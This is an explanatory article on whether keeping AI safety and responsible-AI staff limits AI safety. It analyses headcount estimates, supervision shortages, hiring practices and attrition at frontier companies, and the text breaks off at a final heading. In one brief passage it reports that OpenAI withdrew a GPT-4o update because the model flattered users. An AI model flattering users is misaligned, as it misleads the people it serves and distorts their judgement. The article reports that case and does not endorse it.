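# Is keeping responsible AI workers a bottleneck for AI safety?

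## What does it mean to say that people are the bottleneck?

A responsible AI worker is someone whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Their job title may mention ethics, safety, alignment, safeguards or policy, and they may work for a company, a university, a government institute or a charity. The jobs that get the most attention are at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* (August 2026), some researchers have left those companies in protest, warning that the technology is advancing too quickly or objecting to its uses.

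People draw opposite lessons from such departures. Some argue that these workers are so few and so hard to replace that losing them or wearing them out makes AI less safe. Others argue that turnover matters little, because AI safety depends on companies' incentives and on how much money, computing power and authority they give to safety work, regardless of who does it. The two sides disagree about the facts and about the word "bottleneck", which people use to mean anything from "important" to "the only thing that matters".

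### Two groups of workers

Responsible AI and ethics teams developed in the 2010s in response to harms that AI products were already causing, such as face recognition that failed more often on darker skin, or hiring software that scored women lower. Someone on such a team might spend the first half of a week running a model on test data split by sex, age or language, to see whether its mistakes affect one group more than others. They might spend the rest of the week reviewing products that other teams want to launch, documenting for customers what a system is unfit for, and trying to persuade a product manager to delay a launch.

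AI safety or alignment teams were formed to address the risks of loss of control and catastrophe. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's stated mission is to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly an autonomous system that can do most economically valuable work, and since its founding it has employed researchers to find ways to keep such a system from posing catastrophic dangers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks, includes companies' replies describing what these teams now do. OpenAI listed tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended), oversight and control, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability and safeguards,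 and a "frontier red team", which tests the company's own models for the damage they could do.

A person who tests models for dangerous capabilities might start the week by writing a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in real software. They then run the newest version of a model on those tasks, with enough tools and attempts that a failure is evidence the model can't do them. Finally, they compare the score with the threshold in the company's safety policy and write up the result before the people who decide on the release meet.

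Safety teams also differ in how far ahead they look. In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as classifiers that block harmful requests, from forward-looking research, such as deliberately building misaligned models to study them. If the person who maintains a classifier leaves, the next release may suffer within weeks, but if someone leaves an interpretability project, years may pass before anyone notices, and by then nobody can say how much the departure mattered.

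The ethics and safety camps have often quarrelled. Some researchers who study bias or the treatment of the workers who train models think talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, though NDTV Profit also described the camps as starting to band together over the speed of development. The distinction has also blurred inside companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its standard pre-launch checks now include tests for emotional reliance and self-harm, alongside its work on catastrophic risk.

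### How many there are

Nobody keeps a register of these people, but McAleese (2025) published a detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. An FTE is one person's full-time work, or the equivalent in part-time work. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the estimated total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years.

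McAleese tried to list every organisation and estimated the size of each from its staff page, its people's LinkedIn profiles and its published work. McAleese described the final numbers as intuitive guesses. The technical list has 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. METR is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests companies' models or investigates their incidents.

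Readers who knew the field thought this too low. One was surprised at how small the Anthropic and DeepMind entries were, and another put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. A third noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years rose with each new count, as if each count found people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, this reader estimated, the true 2025 figure is 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. Applying the same correction to policy and advocacy staff would bring the whole field to between 1,650 and 2,200. That total rests on two guesses, but it is plausible that the original count was too low.

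The count also leaves out most people who work on AI ethics. It includes two institutes that study present harms, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each, but no responsible AI team at Microsoft, Amazon or IBM. So the 1,100 covers AI safety in the narrower sense, and the number of responsible AI workers in the broad sense must be higher by an unknown amount.

McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical headcount. This is probably too low, because the calculation gives each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding. A company that grew from 5 safety researchers to 40 counts as 40 throughout, so the curve rises only when new organisations appear. A rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, although some of it comes from McAleese including organisations that the first count had left out. One commenter put the growth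 of research on AI capabilities at 30 to 40% a year. If that is right, the safety field has been shrinking relative to capabilities research, even while doubling every three or four years.

The circulated figure for safety staff inside the companies is 373 people across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. It comes from Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), a Bloomberg column published on 18 March and reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies would not give Olson their own numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work.

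The estimates could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with uninformative titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and need not be employees. It will also have missed people whose public profiles don't show that they work on safety. Anthropic, which had 119 people on the list, told Olson that this figure "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also objected that the estimates were too low, but none of the three companies offered a better one.

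Glass.ai's count of 119 for Anthropic is about three times McAleese's 40, though the two counts are only six months apart. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but definitions probably explain more. McAleese aimed to count full-time technical safety researchers, while Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. The choice of definition can therefore make the number look alarming or reassuring.

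Attempts to get newer figures from the companies themselves have mostly failed. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked how many full-time-equivalent technical staff worked on each safety team. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+". A year earlier Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had told the institute that this information was confidential, and xAI had reported three safety engineers and one person working on product safety. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three figures for the public to track, but they cover the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power, not headcount.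 Olson's figure from March therefore seems to be the latest that covers the largest companies together.

### The argument, premise by premise

Small numbers do not make a bottleneck. A lighthouse needs one keeper, and a second would add nothing. To get from "there are few of them" to "keeping them is what limits AI safety", the argument needs five premises:

1. The work lowers risk.
2. Few people can do it.
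3. Those people leave at a harmful rate.
4. Replacements are slow to arrive, or worse at the job.
5. Nothing else limits the work more tightly.

The claim fails if any one of these conditions fails. If the work does not lower risk, because nobody uses the evaluations or because the research makes models more capable as much as it makes them safer, then leaving a job unfilled does not raise risk. If plenty of people can do the work, the company can hire another applicant. If hardly anyone leaves, there is no retention problem to fix, however valuable each person is. If replacements come quickly and do well, a high exit rate mainly makes more work for recruiters. And if the tightest limit is computing power or management's willingness to act, the people who stay will spend their time waiting for it.

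Scarcity and slow replacement can each occur without the other. A new technique may have ten practitioners in the world but take only three months to learn. A job may have many qualified candidates who each need a year to learn how a particular company's models, tools and politics work, knowledge that is largely unwritten.

An argument that depends on five premises is weaker than it seems to the person making it. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The premises are not in fact independent, because a job that few people can do often takes a long time to learn, so the joint probability would be somewhat higher, though it could not exceed 80%.

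If a premise fails, the argument no longer supports the claim that people are the bottleneck, but retention may still be worthwhile. If a company can keep a good researcher by paying for a three-month sabbatical, it should probably do so, even if more computing power would have helped more. The premises can also be partly true, and truer of some people than of others. The importance of a particular departure depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person stayed. That effect may be close to zero for one engineer but large for the only person who understands how a company's monitoring system works.

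### Bottlenecks and marginal value

The bottleneck in AI safety is best defined as the input whose increase would add most to the result, given the current amounts of the other inputs. Safety work seldom has a bottleneck in the stricter sense of an assembly line, where speeding up any machine but the slowest does nothing. More researchers would add something, and so would more computing time.

In economics, the marginal value of an input is how much the result changes when one unit is added or removed. It can be very different from the input's total value. There would be no safety research without researchers, but the 601st researcher may add little. Much of the rhetoric about indispensable staff mistakes total value for marginal value, as does some of the rhetoric about indispensable computing power.

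Comparing inputs such as people and chips also requires a common unit, usually money. The question is then whether another million dollars would buy more safety if spent on salaries or on computing time. This works for anything with a price, but the authority to hold back a release has none. That makes it easy to leave out of the comparison, and a useful model has to include it.

### Two simple models

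Let L be the number of skilled staff and K the resources they work with, mainly computing power and money. Let A be the share of the staff's findings that management acts on, between 0 and 1.

All three have counterparts in the companies. Anthropic told prospective investors that safety research competes with model development for finite computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (September 2026). Staff and resources can therefore run short separately. On the size of K, Reuters reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Anthropic called this figure conservative because it classified computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. A is harder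 to observe. In 2025, OpenAI's management acted on a finding that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users, and withdrew the update. But the company's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants it to give up.

In the first model, staff and resources can partly stand in for each other:

safety output = A · √(L · K)

Doubling both staff and resources doubles output, while doubling only one raises it by 41%. If 20% of the staff leave and resources stay the same, output falls by about 11%, to √0.8 of its previous level. The loss is less than 20% because each remaining person has 25% more computing power and money. The marginal value of one more person is half the average output per person.

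The square root is an assumption that staff and resources matter equally. If staff matter more, so that output varies with L to the power 0.8 and K to the power 0.2, losing 20% of staff reduces output by 16%. If the two powers are swapped, the same loss reduces output by about 4%.

In the second model the inputs cannot substitute for each other at all:

safety output = A · (the smaller of L and K)

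Here K must be measured as the number of researchers the resources can keep busy. If a team of 100 has computing power for 150, staff are the short input, and losing 20 people reduces output by the full 20%. If it has computing power for only 60, 40 people's worth of time is already wasted, and losing 20 people doesn't reduce output at all. If it has computing power for 90, losing 20 people reduces output from 90 to 80, which happens to be the same 11% drop as in the first model.

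| Case | 20% of staff leave | Resources grow by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs partly substitute | output falls 11% | output rises 10% |
| No substitution, staff well short | output falls 20% | no change |
| No substitution, resources well short | no change | output rises 20% |
| A close to zero, either model | almost nothing to lose | almost nothing to gain |

No real team fits either formula. The second is probably more accurate in the weeks after someone leaves, and the first a year later. When the only person who knows how to run an evaluation leaves, extra computing power doesn't help at first. Given time, colleagues can rebuild the evaluation, automate parts of it, or switch to projects that need fewer people.

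The factor A multiplies everything, so the opposing side cares most about the last row of the table. In the first model, with 100 staff and matching resources, losing 20 people reduces output by 9.5 units if management acts on 90% of findings. If management acts on only 5%, the same loss reduces output by about half a unit. Persuading management to act on 10% instead would add five units, more than nine times the gain from keeping those 20 people. Finding out which input is actually short at the frontier companies takes evidence beyond these formulas.

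They also treat A as fixed, regardless of who is on the staff. People who worry about departures would dispute that, with some reason, since a finding often gets considered because a respected person insists on it. If A fell from 0.5 to 0.4 when 20% of the staff left, because the leavers were the ones executives listened to, the total loss in the first model would be 28% rather than 11%. A could also rise if a public resignation embarrassed a company into taking the next warning seriously.

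### A staffing example

Attrition can mean leaving a team, an employer or the whole field. The arithmetic below covers only people who leave the field. When someone moves from one safety team to another, the first employer loses a worker, but the number of people in the field stays the same.

McAleese's figures are 600 technical FTEs and growth of 21% a year. If 10% also leave each year, a round number chosen for illustration and not a measurement, the field has to hire 126 people to grow and 60 to replace those who leave, or 186 in total. If employers halve the exit rate to 5%, the field needs 30 replacements and 156 hires in total.

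Halving exits would thus reduce the number of hires needed from 186 to 156, or by 16%, and would be very hard for any employer to achieve. Two thirds of the 186 hires are for growth and would be needed even if nobody left. Replacing people who leave requires more hires than growth does only if the exit rate is above 21%. At an assumed exit rate of 30%, the field would need 306 hires, and halving exits would reduce that by 90.

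But the field may not be able to expand hiring easily. If hiring stays at 186 and the exit rate falls to 5%, the field ends the year with 756 people instead of 726. That is 4% more staff and, in the model with partial substitution, 2% more output. If hiring stays at 31% of headcount each year, the gain compounds. After five years, the field has about 1,900 people with the lower exit rate and about 1,560 with the higher one. That is 22% more people, and 11% more output if resources are the same in both cases.

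The calculation so far counts everyone equally and assumes that a new hire replaces a leaver immediately. In practice, vacancies and training time add to the work lost. If we assume that a post stays empty for three months and the new hire's output then rises steadily from zero to the leaver's level over six months, each departure loses half a person-year of work, and preventing 30 departures saves 15 person-years. If we assume instead that the post stays empty for six months and the new hire takes two years to reach the leaver's level, each departure loses one and a half person-years, and preventing 30 saves 45. That is 7.5% of the whole field's working time, not counting the time colleagues spend training new hires.

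Seniority changes the answer more. A field of 600 people that has grown 21% a year had about 231 people five years ago. If 10% leave each year at every level of experience, 59% of those people remain, leaving 137 veterans with at least five years of experience. If 5% leave each year, 179 remain. Both fields have 600 people and have grown equally fast, but the second has nearly a third more veterans. Recruiters can't make up the difference quickly, because new hires need five years to become veterans. That matters a good deal if senior people are the hard ones to find, as hiring managers in the field report.

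Now suppose every new hire needs a veteran as supervisor for the first year, and each veteran can supervise only one. The field with the 10% exit rate can supervise 137 of its 186 newcomers, so it cannot keep growing at 21% without leaving 49 people without a supervisor. The field with the 5% rate has 156 newcomers and can supervise 179. On these assumptions, retention decides whether the field can grow at its present pace. But if each veteran can supervise two newcomers, both fields have more than enough supervisors, and supervision is no longer a bottleneck.

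## Are there too few people who can do the work?

Supervision limits the growth of AI safety only if senior researchers are scarce and each can take on few newcomers. People who hire in the field believe both. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. They worked for AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and the questions were mostly about technical research. They said that plenty of talented juniors want to join, but organisations can't absorb them because too few senior people can supervise.

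Supervising a junior researcher means helping to choose a question, noticing when an experiment can't answer it, and sometimes advising them to discard a month's work. A senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people well, even when there is money for more salaries. An employer whose supervisors are fully occupied therefore turns down juniors it could have trained and looks for people who can set their own direction and contribute at once. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, the employer also gives great weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. According to Teichman, such a recommendation counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

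Frontier AI companies also need engineers who build safety methods into products. These engineers must reduce a model's harmful output without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can practise this outside such a company, and it takes the skills of a senior software engineer, so the companies mostly fill these posts from their own engineering staff. Few outsiders qualify, but if one of these engineers leaves, the company may already employ a replacement.

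Teichman's study gives impressions from interviews and doesn't include a count of how many of the 23 named supervision as their main problem. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it trains researchers and its post both describes fellowships as crucial to hiring and asks for donations. But a programme that takes in many juniors gains little by reporting that employers have more juniors than they can use.

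BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks. It then recommends BlueDot's own course as the way into the field. The field is small, so some managers may have spoken to both organisations.

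### Rejected applicants and empty posts

The supply of juniors is large for the size of the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from May 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships this year, about twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in September 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the reviewer's unpublished data. The review appeared on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many of AI safety's staff.

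There are far too few research jobs for all these fellows. In the earlier staffing example, the technical field needed 186 new people a year. Even if the field is twice as large as McAleese estimated, five to seven fellows finish for every opening. The actual competition is lower because some fellows return to their degrees or start another fellowship, but a great many would have to do so to close the gap.

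MATS reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and 804 reached the stage where mentors chose among them. The mentors ranked 189 of those as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. So a third of the people mentors ranked got no offer at that point, which is fairly direct evidence of too few places. But the mentors left 615 of the 804 unranked, and nobody knows how many of those they would have wanted with more time to supervise.

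Meanwhile, other posts stay empty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists shortages of research managers, heads of operations, experienced political operators and people who combine technical knowledge with policy skills. Information security skills are also in short supply. AI companies sought them in nearly half their vacancies on one specialist job board, yet few programmes teach them. Some policy jobs are harder to fill because they require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or living in Washington or Brussels. Openings for generalists often draw hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations.

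The reviewer had been in the field for four months and warned that the review relies on a few people who publish a lot, especially MATS staff. The review's section on technical research draws on Teichman's interviews, so its agreement with them about senior researchers adds little evidence. The evidence on operations comes partly from five interviews the reviewer conducted, and the reviewer found hardly any recent public data on policy.

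A field can have many rejected applicants and unfilled posts at the same time, because applicants differ in skill and training them takes supervisors' time. For example, an organisation whose two supervisors are fully occupied might advertise for a third. It gets 400 applications, but 390 are from people who would need supervision themselves, and it judges none of the other ten good enough, so the post stays empty. Perhaps 50 of the 400 could have done well in a junior job, but the organisation can't create junior jobs until it finds a supervisor, so in this case the shortage of senior people causes the surplus of junior ones.

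Application figures also overstate the number of applicants, because one person can apply for many jobs. If 20 employers each have one opening and receive 400 applications, all 8,000 applications could come from 500 people who each applied for 16 of the jobs. That would be 25 people per job, which is still discouraging but far fewer than 400.

Some of these people give up. A reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines*, an EA Forum post by Roman, called this a failure of the job market. The reader argued that when 300 to 500 people apply for a position, an employer can take the top candidate and reject others who are about as capable, and some of those eventually find work in other fields because they need a job. The field loses these people, but they don't appear in any count of attrition because no employer in the field hired them.

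### When a supervisor leaves

If senior people are the scarce group, the field can lose more than one person's research when one of them leaves. How much more depends on how many juniors that person was supervising and how well those juniors manage alone. Teichman gives no typical number of juniors per supervisor. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, just over one each, but the mentors generally also have their own research to do. Someone who supervises as a main part of the job can presumably take several.

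Suppose, using invented figures, that a senior researcher working full-time on research would produce 1 unit a year. Supervising four juniors takes half the senior's time, which reduces this to 0.5. Each junior produces 0.5 units a year with supervision and 0.2 without it. With supervision, the five produce a total of 2.5 units a year.

Suppose the senior leaves and nobody takes over. The four juniors then produce 0.8 units in total. Headcount has fallen by 20% and output by 68%. The 1.7 units lost are more than three times what the senior's own research contributed. If a junior leaves instead, the team loses 0.5 units, and only until it has trained one of the many people who want the job.

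The loss is smaller if colleagues have time to take over the supervision. Supervising the four juniors takes half a person's time, so other senior researchers would have to give up 0.5 units of their own work to do it. The organisation would then lose 1 unit in all, the same amount the leaver could have produced alone. The loss in the first case is 0.7 units larger because no one else is free to supervise the juniors.

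When a senior researcher leaves, the field also loses future researchers. If each junior needs two years of supervision before working independently, the senior has room for two newcomers a year. If the senior's post stays empty for a year, two people don't get a place, and two years later the field has two fewer independent researchers.

The result depends on how much juniors need supervision. If they produce 0.4 units without it, the organisation loses 0.9 units rather than 1.7 when the senior leaves, and it does slightly better to leave them unsupervised than to have its other researchers supervise them. If one of the four is ready to supervise the rest, the loss may be smaller still. Hiring managers' reluctance to take juniors suggests that they think juniors depend heavily on supervision, but none of these interviews measured this.

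### Is the shortage the employers' own doing?

Critics of the field's hiring think employers have created much of the shortage. Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money and hundreds of well-qualified applicants don't create more jobs if their cause is so urgent. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that good credentials often don't match the particular job, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff.

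Nick was unconvinced. Technology companies that badly needed people during the pandemic hired imperfect candidates and trained them, and AI safety organisations could do the same. If management is the limit, they could spend money on middle managers and training. This is a good objection to the claim that people in general are scarce, but a weaker one to the claim that supervisors are, because someone has to train the supervisors first. Even so, money spent on training them now would add supervisors within a few years.

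Some evidence suggests that employers are pickier than their selection methods justify. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what fellows put in their applications with how mentors later rated them. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. One commercial coding test was an especially poor predictor. Applicants who got in had usually scored higher on it than those who didn't, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

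These figures make selection look worse than it is, because the mentors rated only the people who got in. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who plays best on a professional basketball team, even though it helped all of the players get there. MATS concluded that it could use applications to identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking those near the top was largely guesswork. If so, many applicants who narrowly miss a place would probably have done about as well as those who got one.

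However, in an overview of the same analysis, MATS (2026) cautioned against expecting much from changes to selection alone, because the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring method does. A programme could admit more people with little loss of quality, but it would still need someone to supervise them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which is harder to explain by a shortage of supervisors. If a programme has an empty place and a mentor available, it has decided that none of the remaining applicants are good enough. The MATS figures suggest that programmes can't judge this very precisely. The number of places left empty is unknown, so this may explain a little of the shortage or a lot.

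Headcount limits are a simpler cause. Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews clearly had the capacity to grow, but their internal rules on headcount stopped them. Having more capable candidates makes no difference there until someone higher up approves another post. If someone leaves and the team keeps the post, it can hire one of the people it previously had no room for.

Narrow recruiting networks may matter more for senior posts. Replying to Nick, Alex Parry argued that organisations linked to effective altruism put so much weight on experience inside the movement that someone with two years of it can be chosen over a manager who has held far more responsible jobs elsewhere. Parry based this on conversations with mid-career professionals, who have a personal interest in believing it, but Teichman's finding about references also suggests it. A person who has run a government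 department for 15 years is unlikely to know anyone whose recommendation an AI safety charity would trust.

Readers of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* raised a similar objection. The review states that there are close to no pools of experienced "fieldbuilders", people who recruit, train and connect others, outside the AI safety community. When one reader questioned this, the reviewer explained that such people exist but have no common job title or professional network through which to find them. Another reader still found the claim astounding, because environmental, labour and religious movements have done this work for decades and have their own networks, many of them on LinkedIn. Either way, the problem is less a lack of people than the difficulty of recruiting them, which a determined employer could overcome.

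Recruiting from outside the field could probably help with supervision too. Universities employ many people who supervise researchers, and according to the review, a good research manager need not be a great researcher. The supply is limited, because newcomers would have to learn the field and small charities can't match technology companies' salaries. But if employers can teach an experienced manager about AI safety in a year, that is much quicker than turning a new graduate into an experienced manager.

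An employer that rejects good candidates for senior posts today will probably also reject them when it needs to replace someone who leaves, so departures hurt even if employers created the shortage themselves. But if the critics are right, learning to hire from outside would let employers fill their existing vacancies and make departures less harmful.

### AI governance in ordinary companies

Most companies that use AI don't train frontier models, and their responsible AI workers do different jobs, such as assessing the risks of a hiring tool or checking that it complies with the law. In spring 2024 the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. It published the results with Credo AI, a software company, as the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. When asked what made AI governance difficult, 31%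 of respondents chose a shortage of qualified AI professionals, although the report's summary gives 23.5% and doesn't explain the difference. More chose a poor understanding of the technology (49%), a poor understanding of the organisation's obligations (49%) or budget constraints (32%).

More recent figures show the work expanding. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI-specific governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025, and the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The main obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%), budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). A gap in knowledge may mean that a company can't find an expert, or that it hasn't trained its staff.

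These companies can hire from a much larger pool than AI safety charities do. In the IAPP survey, half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and several companies in the report chose managers from privacy or a similar field. Someone who has spent years assessing how a company handles personal data already knows how to question a product team and document a risk. They mainly need to learn about AI.

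Employers may be overloading the privacy professionals who could do this work. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy practitioners for its 2026 report. The median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Some of the drop may come from a different mix of respondents. But if privacy teams are shrinking while companies also give them AI governance, then people who could do the work exist, but employers are choosing to employ fewer of them.

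## How often do they leave?

A shortage of senior researchers makes retention urgent only if those researchers leave often. Figures on departures are easy to misread because some count people who leave a team, some count people who leave an employer, and some count people who leave the field of AI safety. A researcher who moves from OpenAI's alignment team to its interpretability team has left only a team. One who stays at OpenAI but switches to making models more capable has left the field, but a count of resignations would miss that departure.

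The rates can differ widely even for one group of people. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team, which built a system for predicting protein structures, did no safety work, but its history is unusually easy to follow because its paper lists 29 authors. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that 13 of them have since left the company. DeepMind had also moved most of the original authors to other projects within about a year, so the team lost many more people than the company did.

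### Whole companies

The most detailed public figures measure how many people leave an employer. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that 80% of people who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, about 11% left each year at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta.

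The retention rate depends on which employees are counted. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the 80% as the rate for employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had started the month before. If Anthropic hired evenly over those two years and people left at the same pace, the rate for this group would be about 90%, because the average person would have been hired only a year earlier.

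DeepMind's figure may be too high. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they draw their normal salary, do no work, and may still list DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn. Anthropic's figure is old. It covers people who joined by early 2023, when the company was small. Anthropic's technical staff has since grown by about 150% a year, or roughly sixteenfold in three years, so most current employees were not in the sample.

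SignalFire (2026) didn't update the retention rates for AI companies, but it reported attrition of about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies, compared with about 13% for sales and design staff. If 9% is a yearly rate, 83% of engineers would remain after two years, slightly more than at Anthropic. But Meta is one of those 12 companies, and its two-year retention rate implies attrition of 20% a year. Meta's rate covers new recruits in every kind of job, while the 9% covers engineers of any tenure, and the two figures are from different years. Definitions alone can produce a gap this large, which is a good reason not to read much into the two-point difference between Anthropic and DeepMind.

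SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. These ratios compare the direction of moves between two companies, so they would be the same whether 1% or 30% of OpenAI's engineers left each year.

The newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

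| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied exits per year | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in technical staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | no figure |

Hires per departure is a poor measure of retention because it rises whenever a company hires faster, even if nobody changes their mind about leaving. Let g be a company's growth over a year and d its departures, both as a share of headcount at the start. The company has to hire g to grow and d to replace the leavers, so:

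hires per departure = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d

If 10% of staff left each company every year, the growth rates in the table would give Anthropic about 16 hires per departure, OpenAI 11 and DeepMind fewer than 4. Most of Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in this ratio would therefore appear even if staff were equally likely to leave either company.

The formula can also estimate departures from a company's ratio and growth rate. Anthropic's ratio of 22 and growth of 152% imply departures equal to about 7% of its starting headcount, and the same calculation gives 21% for OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 only. But they rank the two companies in the same order as SignalFire's different data did, so OpenAI probably does lose people faster than Anthropic.

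The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12 to 2 is harder to interpret. With exits steady at 10%, slower hiring could explain the whole drop. The starting ratio may also be inflated, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023 and Zeki may have counted those transfers as arrivals.

Neither source separates out safety staff. SignalFire counted everyone, including recruiters and salespeople. Zeki left out managers and non-technical staff, which excludes most policy workers and probably the heads of some safety teams. Even high turnover among safety staff would barely change the totals, because they were only a little over 3% of employees at four large AI companies in the Glass.ai count. If 40% of them left in a year while 10% of everyone else did, the overall rate would be 10.9%.

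### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that about 16 were left by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

The 14 departures Kokotajlo counted are far more than OpenAI's normal losses. At the company-wide two-year retention rate of 67%, about 12.5% of staff leave in eight months (1 − 0.67^(1/3) ≈ 0.125), which is about four people from a group of 30.

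The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 30 had independently had a 12.5% chance of leaving, the chance of 14 or more departures would be about one in 200,000. Kokotajlo's memory could be off by a few people, but Goldman named ten who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the company's "superalignment" team. The chance of ten or more departures would still be only about one in 400.

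But people in a small group don't leave independently. When two leaders resign, those who joined to work with them have a reason to go too, and each exit makes the team lonelier for those who remain. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were individually giving up. But they were reacting to the same company and events, so the 14 departures may amount to only a few independent ones. The calculation is good evidence that something unusual happened to this group, but it can't show that safety staff generally leave more often than their colleagues.

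The count has other weaknesses. It comes from one former employee, who had publicly called the race to build such systems reckless, and there is no published list of the 30. OpenAI's reply to Goldman defended its safety record but gave no other number. "Working on AGI safety" is also a loose category, and including a few more people at the edges would lower the rate. Finally, the group drew attention because so many people had left it. Reporters had no reason to write about a safety team that lost one person in 2024, so anyone who generalises from the cases in the news will overestimate the usual rate.

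The comparison rate is imperfect too. SignalFire's 67% covers people in their first two years at OpenAI, mostly before 2024. Other research teams at the company may also have lost more people than usual in 2024, after the board fired and rehired Sam Altman, the chief executive. If the departure rate had doubled across OpenAI, the expected loss from a group of 30 would rise from four people to seven or eight, still only a little more than half the number the safety group lost.

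All of this is about people leaving their employer. More people left their team, because OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team and some of those who stayed moved to similar projects elsewhere in the company. Fewer people left the field; Leike, for example, went to Anthropic.

### Leaving the field

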